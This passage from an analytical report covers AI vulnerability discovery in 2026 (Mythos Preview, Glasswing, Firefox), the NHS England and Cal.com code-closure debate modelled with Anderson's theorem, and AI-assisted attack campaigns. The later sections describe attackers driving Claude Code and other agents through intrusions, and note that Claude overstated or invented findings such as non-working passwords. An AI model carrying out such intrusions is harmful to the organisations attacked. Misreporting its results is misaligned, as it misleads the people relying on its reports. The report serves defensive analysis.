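Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes in one release, about 12 times as many as the 22 from the older Opus 4.6, but Mozilla credits the increase to both better models and much better ways of running them. Mozilla had not yet built its own scaffold when Anthropic sent the first batch of flaws. It says Opus 4.6 also found an impressive number of unknown flaws when run in the new scaffold, though it doesn't give a separate count.

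In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. He complains that Anthropic asks people to trust its results without seeing the details. Mozilla's numbers can't settle whether Mythos is better, because Mozilla has not published a test of different models on the same files at the same cost. XBOW's benchmark is better evidence that Mythos outperforms Opus 4.6, but it also suggests that Mythos's lead over other models may disappear at equal cost.

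Other models also find serious flaws in Firefox. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released in October, fixed 167 flaws, of which Mozilla credited 41 to OpenAI. All 41 were high severity, and 34 came from OpenAI's security agent. By then, Mozilla had been searching the browser with strong models for eight months. Unless these flaws were in new code, Mozilla had missed them or not yet reached them, so even a well-equipped owner can gain from having others search its code with a different system.

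The count of 167 flaws is not directly comparable with earlier counts in Mozilla's security notices. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each internally found memory flaw instead of grouping them.

### Glasswing's findings from April to November

At the launch of Project Glasswing in April 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. It kept the model from the public and offered it to organisations that build or maintain important software. The project had about 50 partners by late May, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that it later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

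In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider programme with three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that open-source maintainers and security teams protecting their own systems can apply for the lowest level. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest level, which has the fewest restrictions.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the tools that the company and its partners used. One, a scaffold, has the model map the code, start further agents to scan parts of it, sort the findings and write reports. Another identifies the parts an attacker would most likely target, so the model can examine those first.

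The partners report finding many flaws, but their results are hard to check. In the first month or so they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. The figure of 129,000 covers April to July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that it comes from only 33 organisations. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. This estimate is a guess, because the organisations that answered may have been the ones that found the most.

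Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself, and the public can follow each stage of this work. The May figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance and Anthropic's first report, and the November figures come from the dashboard Anthropic (2026) maintains.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
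| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

No human has checked most of the candidates. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009, or 94.2%, to be real. Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the firms' review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

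Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is much less impressed. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, using Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings instead of the dashboard's total. The ledger probably lags behind the dashboard because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, but Garrity is right that the two don't match. He also counted more than 1,600 findings marked as duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

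Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. Most of the flaws may have been of little use in real attacks, or attackers may not have found them before the fixes came out, which was Glasswing's aim.

### What maintainers receive

Maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, have to check whether each report is correct. The first Mythos scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, produced five findings. According to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security and one was a real vulnerability (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

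Later reports to curl came from OSS Scanner, a free service that maintainers must apply for. It repeatedly scans a project's code and sends the findings directly to them. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports. Curl's developers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. They had therefore assessed about four reports for every vulnerability they confirmed.

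That is far below Anthropic's rate of 94.2%, but the two figures measure different things. The security firms had checked the findings behind Anthropic's figure, and these firms accept some bugs that a maintainer would not treat as vulnerabilities. Curl is also only one project. Still, a maintainer who receives unreviewed reports shouldn't expect nine out of ten to need urgent fixes.

The models also seem to overrate severity. Among findings in Anthropic's ledger that had ratings from both Claude and the maintainers in September, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. When nearly every report is marked urgent, the ratings don't much help maintainers with limited time decide which to read first. Anthropic says some maintainers have asked it to slow down.

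### The case that audits favour defenders

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that making flaws easier to find will end a long-standing advantage for attackers. Large programs used to have more flaws than their owners had the resources to find, while an attacker could spend months looking for just one. With AI, the owner can hope to find them all. Each fix protects every user who installs it, and fixing one flaw can stop an attack that needs several in a row.

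Mozilla has not seen Mythos Preview find any flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it thinks a program designed for people to understand has a finite number of flaws. But it warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to follow, which would weaken this argument.

How much an audit helps depends on how complete it is. Suppose an attack needs one flaw in each of two layers of defence, each layer has $n$ exploitable flaws, and the owner independently fixes each flaw with probability $q$. The attack remains possible only if at least one flaw is left in both layers, which has the probability

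$$(1 - q^n)^2$$

If each layer has five flaws and the owner fixes 90% of them on average, the attack remains possible about 17% of the time. With 50 flaws in each layer, it remains possible 99% of the time, and the owner would have to fix about 99% of the flaws to lower the figure to 16%. So fixing most of the flaws in a large program may not stop an attacker who can find the rest.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the attacker's model tends to find the same flaws as the owner's, because the attacker is then likely to miss the flaws that the owner missed. Anthropic says that it increasingly sees different parties find the same flaws. Owners who have already fixed those flaws benefit from this overlap, but it puts those with a long list of unfixed reports at greater risk.

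An owner can also redesign a program so that a whole group of flaws becomes useless to attackers. After outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared objects, Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. Mozilla later saw in its records that AI agents had tried this route many times without success. This kind of change works without anyone having to find each flaw, so it avoids the problem in the calculation.

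### How quickly fixes are made and installed

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Schneier accepted Mozilla's argument that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

Some organisations can fix flaws quickly. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and Firefox has released new versions more often since September 2026, with versions 158 and 159 two weeks apart in October. Companies that fix their own code also don't have to persuade a volunteer to do it. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers. In about three months, open-source maintainers had patched fewer than 100 of the flaws that Anthropic had sent them.

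But owning the code doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches released so far, against about 135,000 flaws found by the 33 partners and Anthropic together. That implies a fix rate of about 7%, though the true share is probably higher because one patch can fix several flaws and partners may not have reported every fix. It would have to be far higher for fixes to have kept pace with discoveries.

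Anthropic said in May that serious flaws in open-source software took two weeks to patch on average. This figure presumably covered only flaws that already had a patch, which would leave out the slowest cases. The dashboard suggests slower progress. It listed 421 patched flaws in early September and 629 on 2 November, or about 26 more a week. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458 flaws already reported to them, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The real backlog is smaller, because some of those reports are wrong or not worth fixing and the dashboard misses some fixes. Most of the time probably goes into confirming the flaw, reviewing the change and releasing it, which people still have to do, since the systems in DARPA's contest wrote patches in less than an hour.

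Anthropic will soon give maintainers less time to fix the flaws it reports. Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately and waits, traditionally for 90 days, before publishing it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait only 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027 and 45 days for others. Anthropic reasons that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, so keeping it secret for months protects users less than it used to. Anthropic will include a patch with its report where possible, but if maintainers still can't keep up, more flaws will become public before there is a fix.

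Anthropic's dashboard doesn't track whether users have installed the fixes, and how long that takes varies by product. Firefox can update most of its users within weeks, while the Linux fixes in Shehada and Qian's study typically took months to reach Pixel phones. Companies that test updates before installing them now have more patches to test. One release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, contained over five times as many patches as usual.

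Two weeks can also be too long, because Mozilla's fixes appear in Firefox's public code before users receive them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used such fixes to compromise six recent Firefox releases. Thomas reports that Mozilla now plans to stagger some fixes by layer of defence. An attacker who works out one flaw from a public fix would then have fewer clues to the second flaw needed to escape the sandbox.

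## Cal.com and NHS England: closing source code to keep AI out

While Mozilla and others used AI to search their code, some organisations decided to hide theirs. Cal.com stopped publishing the source code of its scheduling software in April 2026, after five years of doing so. Two weeks later, NHS England told staff to make all their code repositories (online stores of a program's code and its past versions) private by 11 May unless they had an exemption.

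Closing the code probably makes a service that runs on its owner's servers harder to attack, though not by a large factor. It does little to protect code that attackers have already copied. Cal.com had a reasonable case for closing its code, but NHS England's order is harder to justify because it covered so much harmless material and other people already had copies. A theorem from 2002 helps explain the difference.

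### Cal.com's reasons

In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet (2026), one of the company's founders, gives security as the only reason for closing the code. He argues that breaking into an application used to take an experienced hacker and a lot of time. Now, he says, anyone can have AI search an entire public codebase, so publishing the code is like giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He adds that new AI security products each report different flaws, which makes it hard to know whether the code is secure.

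His main example is a 27-year-old flaw that AI found in an open-source BSD operating system known for its attention to security. The example shows that people can miss a flaw in public code for decades. It is weaker evidence for closing code, because hiding the code would not have removed the flaw, and the project's own developers could have found it with the same model.

Cal.com kept some of its code open by releasing a version for hobbyists, called Cal.diy, under a licence that lets anyone use and change the code. Pumfleet says the code behind the company's own service has diverged significantly from this version, with major rewrites of the parts that handle logins and data. He hopes to return to open source one day but gives no date or conditions, and Cal.com doesn't seem to have announced a change since.

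FOSS Force, a news site about open-source software, called the decision "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system is designed. The objection to this goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who advised in 1883 that cipher designers should assume the enemy knows how the cipher works, so that only the key has to stay secret. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, responded to the decision by saying it would keep its own code open.

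Kerckhoffs's advice is a good reason not to depend on secret code, but secrecy can still help if it forces attackers to spend more effort. Cal.com had to weigh that extra effort against the help it would lose from outsiders who read the code and report flaws.

### NHS England's order

NHS England had published much of its software so that other organisations could build on it. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes the internal guidance that reversed this policy. From 11 May, all repositories had to be private by default, and one could be public only if there was an "explicit and exceptional need" and an engineering board approved it. Teams had until 6 May to ask for an exemption.

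NHS England's guidance gave a broader reason than Cal.com's. It warned that public repositories can reveal a system's architecture, configuration and context as well as its code, and that models such as Mythos can read and reason about all of this on a large scale. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while NHS England assessed the impact of AI, and that the organisation would still publish code where there was a clear need.

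A report of flaws seems to have prompted the order. According to HSJ (2026), a health service trade journal, researchers with access to Mythos had told NHS England that the model could find serious vulnerabilities in open-source software used across the NHS. One of them, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz of the non-profit Software Stewardship Lab, said these flaws could seriously affect public services but were "not unique to the NHS", and that restricting access to the code would not improve security.

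If the flaws were in components that many organisations share, Harbuz is right about those flaws, because the components' code stays public elsewhere whatever NHS England does with its own repositories. Closing those repositories could at most hide which components a given service uses.

Security may not have been the only motive. NHS England removed its open-source policy pages in December 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos, and described this as routine tidying of its website. Root.cz's *Britové se bojí Mythosu a mění pravidla pro veřejné repozitáře* cites an unnamed source who said there were security worries, but also doubts about whether the NHS had the capacity to maintain open-source software.

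Some security experts supported the order. Saif Abed, who runs a cybersecurity consultancy, told Digital Health News it was a sensible temporary step, but he expected NHS England to follow it with a published threat assessment and a funded plan. *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest post for the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, criticises the lack of a published threat model and of evidence that the closures took a meaningful advantage away from attackers.

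FSFE, a European charity that campaigns for free software, argues in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that closing the code would stop independent experts from inspecting it and reporting problems, while attackers could still study running systems, compiled programs and existing copies of the code.

### The Government Digital Service's advice

On 14 May, three days after the deadline, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which advises British public bodies on technology, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It recommends that public bodies keep code open by default and close it only where publishing it would create a specific and credible route to harm. This is almost the opposite of NHS England's policy, though the document doesn't name NHS England.

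GDS accepts that publishing source code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and speed up attackers' analysis, and that AI may increase this advantage. But it thinks the advantage is usually small compared with the effect of having flaws and being slow to fix them. It also warns that private repositories can create a false sense of security, and that reopening them becomes harder over time as teams stop preparing their code for publication.

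Under the GDS advice, a team that wants to close a repository has to write a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what publication would give them and how harm could realistically follow. Any exception should be narrow and expire on a set date unless renewed. Teams that publish code must meet a minimum standard, which includes a named owner, a way to report flaws, deadlines for fixing serious ones and no passwords in the code. A team that can't meet the standard should improve the system or retire it, because private code still needs maintenance.

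The main weakness of the advice is its evidence. GDS cites "user research" for its view of what drives the risk, but gives no measurement of how much source code helps an attacker who uses AI. The controlled tests described earlier found benefits ranging from slight to very large, so "modestly" is about right for some systems and too low for others.

Terence Eden, who used to run open technology policy at NHSX, a former NHS technology unit, welcomed the advice in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (2026). He suggested that GDS should perhaps have the power to veto decisions like NHS England's. GDS apparently cannot make NHS England comply. OpenSSF notes that NHS England has considerable operational independence and that GDS standards are enforced inconsistently across government.

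*Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) found no sign by late November that the advice had changed NHS England's course. At least 152 more repositories had disappeared from public view since the start of September, and about a third of the total had gone since May. Näder works for FSFE, which campaigns against the policy, but the figures come from a public log of deleted repositories. Earlier counts ranged from nearly 200 to over 850 in mid-May.

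### Anderson's theorem

Both sides of the debate assume that open code helps either attackers or defenders more. In 2002, Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that in an ideal world it helps both equally. He used a model that engineers had developed to predict how fast software becomes more reliable with testing.

Suppose that each random test of a program has a small probability $E_i$ of hitting flaw $i$, and that the owner fixes a flaw as soon as a test hits it. The probability that flaw $i$ survives $t$ tests is $e^{-E_i t}$. The rate at which the next test hits some surviving flaw is then

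$$E(t) = \sum_i E_i\, e^{-E_i t} \approx \frac{K}{t}$$

where $K$ depends on the quality of the original code. The sum in Anderson's main text leaves out the first $E_i$, so it counts surviving flaws instead of giving the rate at which tests hit them. The appendix includes this factor and derives $K/t$ correctly.

The rate falls slowly because some flaws are much harder to hit than others. Testing soon removes the easy ones, and the very hard ones remain but rarely matter. After $t$ tests, most of the danger comes from flaws that a test hits about once in $t$ attempts. If the program has roughly the same number of flaws at each order of magnitude of difficulty, ten times as much testing reduces the danger tenfold. This matches a rule of thumb in safety engineering that software meant to run for 100,000 hours between failures needs at least 100,000 hours of testing.

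Now suppose that closing the code makes each flaw $\lambda$ times harder to hit for anyone without the code. If the owner tests with full access and only the attackers lack the code, they hit flaws at the rate

$$\sum_i \frac{E_i}{\lambda}\, e^{-E_i t} \approx \frac{K}{\lambda t}$$

With $\lambda = 4$, closing the code cuts the danger to a quarter. But if everyone who tests the program lacks the code as well, the testing removes fewer flaws and the gain disappears:

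$$\sum_i \frac{E_i}{\lambda}\, e^{-E_i t/\lambda} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{K}{t/\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}$$

This is the same rate as for a program that is open to everyone. (Anderson's printed formula for the first case has $\lambda$ in the exponent, where it belongs only in the second, but both of his results are right.)

The second case was realistic for commercial software in 2002, when a company might give a few dozen paid testers the source code and then send tens of thousands of volunteers only the compiled program. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, points out that even if $\lambda$ were 100, the volunteers' testing would soon outweigh the paid testers'.

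Anderson wanted to identify which departures from the ideal case make open or closed code safer in practice. For example, Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year at the time, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If only the amount of user testing mattered, Windows should have been far more reliable. He inferred that Linux had better code to begin with or more effective testers.

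### When opening the code wins

Anderson's model can be extended to an owner who has the source code and is deciding whether to publish it. Suppose publishing the code multiplies effective defensive testing by $m$, because outsiders read it and report flaws. Attackers then hit flaws at the rate $K/(mt)$ if the code is open and $K/(\lambda t)$ if it is closed. Opening the code is safer when $m$ exceeds $\lambda$.

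| Code ($\lambda = 4$) | Attackers' rate | Compared with closed code |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | $K/(4t)$ | 1 |
| Open, $m = 2$ | $K/(2t)$ | 2 times as high |
| Open, $m = 10$ | $K/(10t)$ | 0.4 times as high |

So an owner who gets only as much help from outsiders as it provides itself ($m = 2$) would be safer with closed code. More generally, if the owner does an amount $a$ of testing and publication adds an amount $b$ by outsiders, then $m = 1 + b/a$, and opening wins when

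$$b > (\lambda - 1)\,a$$

With $\lambda = 4$, outsiders would have to do more than three times as much useful testing as the owner. Anderson's tie occurs when outsiders do nearly all the testing whether or not the code is open. Publishing the code then makes them $\lambda$ times as effective, so $m$ equals $\lambda$.

Few projects attract that much outside attention. Anderson observes that security depends on the scrutiny a component actually gets, whereas the saying "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow" describes how many people could look at the code. Volunteers tend to fix what annoys them, and few people choose to read device drivers. But programmers may write more carefully when they know others will read their work. If that halved $K$, opening the code would need only half as large an $m$ to be the better choice.

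Anderson cites an estimate that $\lambda$ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems, but this predates AI. The experiments by David and Gervais and by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough update. If an agent finds and proves a flaw with probability $p$ when it has the code and $q$ when it doesn't, the model implies

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

| Targets | With source code | Without source code | Implied $\lambda$ |
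|---|---|---|---|
| Small web services | 88% | 61% | 2.3 |
| Small C services | 46% | 5% | 12 |
| Android apps (compiled copy available) | 32.8% | 28.8% | 1.2 |

These figures are crude because the formula wrongly treats every target in a group as equally hard. But they suggest that no single value of $\lambda$ applies to all software. Closing the code gave almost no protection to an app that attackers could download, but a lot to the C services that they could only probe from outside. Cal.com's product and most NHS websites are probably more like the web services, so their $\lambda$ may be nearer 2 than 10.

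### What AI changes in the model

Anderson's result assumes that a program has many independent flaws, that testers find them at random and that the owner fixes them immediately. AI makes all three assumptions somewhat less realistic, but it also changes who does the testing, which may matter more.

An owner can now get a lot of testing without thousands of volunteers by running agents on its own code, with full access, for as long as it is willing to pay. This increases $a$ and moves closed software away from Anderson's tie and towards the case where only attackers lack the code. In that respect, AI has made the argument for closing source code stronger than it was in 2002. But some open-source projects also get far more outside help than before, such as Anthropic's scans and OpenAI's reports to Firefox. A hospital booking form probably can't expect the help that a widely used project can.

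Both sides can now buy tests with computing power. The writer Drew Breunig has argued that security is therefore becoming a matter of spending, in which defenders must spend more tokens on finding flaws than attackers will. The extended model gives a version of this argument. If the owner of a closed program has paid for $D$ tests and an attacker then pays for $A$, the attacker can expect to find about

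$$K \ln\left(1 + \frac{A}{\lambda D}\right)$$

flaws. Only the ratio of $A$ to $D$ matters, so cheaper tokens don't favour either side if both increase their testing by the same factor. An attacker who spends as much as the owner would find $0.69K$ flaws if $\lambda$ were 1 (no benefit from secrecy) and $0.22K$ if it were 4. The owner of an open program could match the lower figure with four times as much testing.

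Users of open code can share this cost. If 1,000 companies rely on the same library, each can pay for a little of the testing and benefit from all of it, whereas the owner of a private program pays alone. However, each company is tempted to let the others pay. Anderson cites an analysis by the economist Hal Varian, who found that when security depends on everyone's total effort, people contribute less than would be best for the group.

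Attackers also have an advantage that $K/t$ doesn't capture. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker would find one of them in about 1,000 hours, but an owner who tested for a million hours would have only a 0.1% chance of having found that same flaw. Testing hardly reduces the danger in such a system, so extra testers don't help much, but secrecy still makes the attacker's job $\lambda$ times longer.

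Slow fixing has a similar effect. In the model, each flaw disappears as soon as a test hits it, but open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. If an owner leaves some known flaws in place, the rate at which attackers hit flaws levels off despite further testing. Attackers who can read the code then hit the remaining flaws $\lambda$ times as often as those who can't, however large $m$ is.

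GDS says that privacy is no substitute for fixing flaws. Fixing also matters more in the model, since secrecy only divides the danger by $\lambda$ while a fix removes it. But the model also implies that closing source code helps most when a system's owner cannot keep up with repairs, which complicates the GDS advice. If the doubts about the NHS's capacity to maintain its code were well founded, temporary closure would have made some sense for its live services, provided that NHS England used the time to fix them.

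Finding one flaw can also lead to others. In 2000, researchers published the first attacks on the processors that protect bank card PINs. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. AI could speed up this process, because someone who discovers a new type of flaw can have agents search every public repository for it within days. Private code would at least take longer to check.

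On the other hand, testers don't search at random, and different testers find different flaws. Anderson notes that after one person has tested a program for a long time and it seems very reliable, another may quickly find several flaws. Pumfleet observed that different AI products also find different flaws and took this as a reason to close the code, but in Anderson's model it is a reason to want more testers of different kinds. Cal.com can buy several of those products, but it won't learn about the flaws that outside researchers would have found with other tools.

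It is unclear whether AI will make $\lambda$ smaller or larger. Agents have become good at finding flaws in compiled programs, which reduces the value of secrecy for software that people can download. For hosted services, weak evidence suggests that AI increases it, since XBOW found that source code helped the stronger Mythos Preview more than it helped Opus 4.6. Source code also shows attackers which parts of a program are new, and Anderson calls this a real advantage because recent code tends to contain the most flaws.

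### Copies and code that is not worth attacking

Attackers may still have the code after it is closed, which the model so far doesn't account for. Someone had already archived all of NHS England's repositories, according to Eden, and GDS warns that researchers or attackers may already have copied even little-known repositories. An attacker with a copy keeps the same advantage against any code that hasn't changed since the copy was made.

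Suppose that a share $s$ of the danger comes from flaws in code written after the closure. An attacker with a copy of everything older then hits flaws at the rate

$$\frac{K}{t}\left[(1-s) + \frac{s}{\lambda}\right]$$

With $\lambda = 4$ and $s = 0.2$, closing the code reduces the danger by 15% instead of 75%. Opening it then needs less help from outsiders to be the better choice, about $m = 1.2$ instead of $m = 4$. Closing becomes more useful as programmers replace the old code, so it would do nothing for an abandoned service but might help one under active development a good deal after a year or two.

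*NHS England*, a page in an index of public-sector code, lists 1,287 repositories, of which only 371 are active. Archived copies of the other 916 are likely to remain accurate because that code is not under active development. If any of it still runs a live service, the owners need to find and fix the flaws or shut the service down, because hiding the code now would not remove the archived copies.

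Many of the repositories also contain little worth attacking. Linuxiac's *NHS England May Make Public GitHub Repositories Private Over AI Concerns* (2026) found that most repositories in one of NHS England's collections were for page designs, prototypes, manuals and accessibility training. In the model, these have a $K$ close to zero, so dividing it by $\lambda$ achieves almost nothing, and the public still loses the chance to reuse them.

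NHS England's worry about context is more plausible, because a diagram of how its systems connect could help an attacker choose a target even if it contained no flaw. But GDS already advises against publishing details such as internal server names and administrators' login pages, and a team can remove these without closing everything else. The withdrawals since September include code for vaccination, screening and primary care, where a flaw could have serious consequences. Some of that code might well have qualified for an exception under the GDS rules, with a threat model and an end date. NHS England instead closed everything by default and gave teams little more than a week to justify keeping their code open.

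Cal.com's decision looks better by the same standards. The company holds customers' data on its own servers, so outsiders cannot download the program that protects the data, while Cal.com can test it with full access. If the rewritten login and data systems were never public, old copies of the code also reveal less about them, and $s$ is large where it matters most. But with $\lambda$ near 2.3, publication would be safer if it brought in more than 1.3 times as much useful testing as Cal.com does itself. Pumfleet doesn't say how many flaws outsiders had reported while the code was open, so nobody outside the company can tell whether closing the code helped or hurt it.

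Closing the source doesn't protect people who run Cal.diy on their own servers, because their code is still public. If Cal.com fixes a shared flaw in its private version, they depend on the company to publish the fix in Cal.diy too.

Studying the split could still answer some questions that the model doesn't. Anderson wanted studies of programs that had split into open and closed versions, to see which became more secure. Cal.com and Cal.diy are an imperfect example, since the closed version had major rewrites and probably attracts more attackers. A useful comparison would require Cal.com to publish the flaws it finds in its private code and how long it takes to fix them.

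## Attackers with coding agents: the misuse cases of 2025 and 2026

The attackers Cal.com and NHS England had in mind do use AI, but so far mostly for familiar kinds of attack on live systems. In three well-documented campaigns, agents or AI-written tools let a few people attack many targets at once, from 19 organisations in one campaign to more than 600 firewalls in another. Many of the attempts failed, especially against well-protected systems.

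A model's developer can refuse requests, close accounts and limit the strongest cyber functions to vetted customers. But it can't take away an attacker's other tools, and the attacker can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, so restricting a closed model probably gains defenders less than a year.

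### GTG-1002: an agent with human supervisors

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

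The group gave Claude Code a browser, software for analysing code and a way to run commands on other machines. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing. The attackers themselves built a scaffold that split each attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results over several days.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and deciding what to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit.

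These times suggest how a small team could handle so many targets. If the agent works for a time $T_a$ and a person then needs a time $T_h$ to review the result, one person can keep about

$$N = \frac{T_a + T_h}{T_h}$$

attacks going at once. With one hour of agent work and ten minutes of review, that is seven attacks. With four hours and two minutes, it is 121.

Review takes longer when the agent makes mistakes. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. A login attempt immediately shows whether a password works, but someone has to judge whether a document is secret. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

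Outsiders have good reasons to doubt the figure of 80% to 90%. Anthropic doesn't define a unit of tactical work. Its estimate relies partly on the rate of requests, which reached several per second, but that rate only shows that software was sending them. An ordinary network scanner sends requests as quickly and makes no important decisions. Anthropic also saw only what passed through Claude, so it would have missed any work that people did elsewhere.

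The report is hard to check in other ways too. It names no victims, gives no exact number of intrusions and lists no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own records. Anthropic also sells Claude for cyber defence, which the report recommends. The report is good evidence that an agent carried out large parts of real intrusions, but weaker evidence of how much the attackers still had to do themselves.

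### FortiGate: hundreds of firewalls and little skill

The next campaign involved much less capable attackers. FortiGate devices are firewalls, which control the traffic into and out of an organisation's network, and many also let staff connect from home. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or about 15 a day. (AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business.)

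The devices' owners had left the administrators' login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check such as a code sent to a phone, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in the devices. There were fewer than 600 victims because some organisations owned several of the devices.

AWS thinks the attacker was one person or a small group, with low-to-medium skill and a financial motive. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help plan the attacks and write the software. The amount of custom software would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. After getting past the firewalls, the attacker took complete password databases from several organisations and went after their backup servers, which is a common step before demanding a ransom.

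The attacker did badly against harder targets. Their notes record repeated failures because owners had installed patches or closed the relevant connections, and the attacker usually moved on to another target. AWS found that the AI's commands were technically accurate, but that the attacker couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan or fix an exploit that failed.

AWS describes AI that wrote plans and scripts, but a person still had to use them and deal with what went wrong. An agent that could test and revise its own attempts might have got further. AWS's account fits RAND's trial, in which chatbots seemed to help novices most at the start of an attack.

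The evidence is unusually detailed because the attacker left plans, code and victims' data on a server that anyone could open, but it doesn't show what the attacker would have achieved without AI. Guessing weak passwords across the internet is an old method, and free scanners can find the login pages. AI probably made more difference to what the attacker could do after getting in.

### Cairn: a domain name and a one-line goal

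By August 2026, attackers could download a complete scaffold for this work, such as Cairn, an open-source system for penetration testing. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) covers an investigation by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, into Chinese-speaking attackers who used a modified version of Cairn.

The attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and gained access or took data at 10 of them. They often typed little more than the target's domain name and a one-line goal. The shortest operation took 20 minutes and the longest more than 50 hours. Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team ran them all, probably to collect intelligence for China, since many of the targets worked on semiconductors, defence or human rights.

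The attackers did serious damage in several cases. They gained access to more than a million member records at a US teachers' union, created administrator accounts at a semiconductor company, and overwrote a document in a live ballot at an industry standards body.

The operators still did some of the work. They gave the agent a list of shared passwords for one target, which someone must have gathered beforehand. The flaws were of familiar types, and Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks and the range of targets without making the attacks more complex. The success rate looks higher than GTG-1002's, but the targets were different and Unit 42 counted any unauthorised access, so comparing the two campaigns doesn't measure how much agents had improved.

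Some attackers have removed people from more of the process. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google found a server running a scaffold that compares popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, then writes and launches an exploit without needing a person's approval. The server also held data stolen from victims, although this doesn't prove that the automated exploits obtained it.

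In another case, from July, an attacker let a DeepSeek model pick targets and start attacks on its own. Unit 42 found that the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work, so an agent that launches attacks by itself doesn't necessarily succeed.

### AISI's 32-step range

Real campaigns differ in their targets, attackers and models, so they can't show how much a better model would have added. AISI's cyber range, The Last Ones, gives every model the same target, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps in nine groups. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

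In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent runs in a standard scaffold with some additional cyber tools and Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common security tools. It can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $85 for Opus 4.6.

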